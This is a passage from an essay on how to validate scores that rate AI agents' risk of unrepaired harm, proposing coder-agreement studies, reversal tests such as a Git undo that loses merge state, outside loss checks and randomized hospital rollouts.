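Epstein and O'Halloran checked that the highest and lowest scores went to laws where they made sense, and that scores fell when Congress and the president were in conflict, as their theory predicted. This is evidence that the index reflects how cautious Congress was. It doesn't show that agencies with higher scores do more harm, and a regulator or insurer would want to know whether AI agents with higher scores do.

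An agent score first requires that independent coders reach similar results. Waghmare and Sufi say a proper study of their classes would need a fixed boundary for which effects count, enough evidence about each tool, and ratings that coders submit before discussing them. Researchers could then measure how much the coders agree beyond chance.

Somebody also has to test the reversals. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved changes in Git while someone was still merging two versions of a project. In both trials, the documented undo command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was unfinished. A coder who had only read the documentation would have rated the action restorable. The hospital could run similar tests on a copy of its register, including realistic later changes by other staff.

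The restorable shares also need a check from outside the hospital. After each successful challenge, an independent researcher could ask the affected party what it lost and how much of that it got back. If suppliers typically recover 40% of their losses from suspensions that coders rated as fully restorable, the coders are rating whether the register entry can be restored rather than how much of the harm can be undone.

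The hardest test of a score is whether it predicts unrepaired harm. Researchers would need to score many agents in advance, audit random samples of their actions, and see which scoring method best predicts unrepaired harm to outsiders. They should also compare each method with a much simpler measure, such as the number of messages an agent sends to outsiders. One hospital couldn't run this test alone. If its agent takes 500 actions a month and one in 10,000 causes serious harm that nobody repairs, the hospital would see one case every 20 months on average.

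Simply comparing agents could also mislead. Hospitals may put the tightest limits on the agents they trust least, so agents with low scores could do more harm. A better study would introduce a hold or an appeals procedure at randomly chosen hospitals first and at the rest later, and compare harm between the two groups in the meantime. It could also offer some hospitals a reward for a lower score, then check whether they had changed their agents or only their lists of action types.
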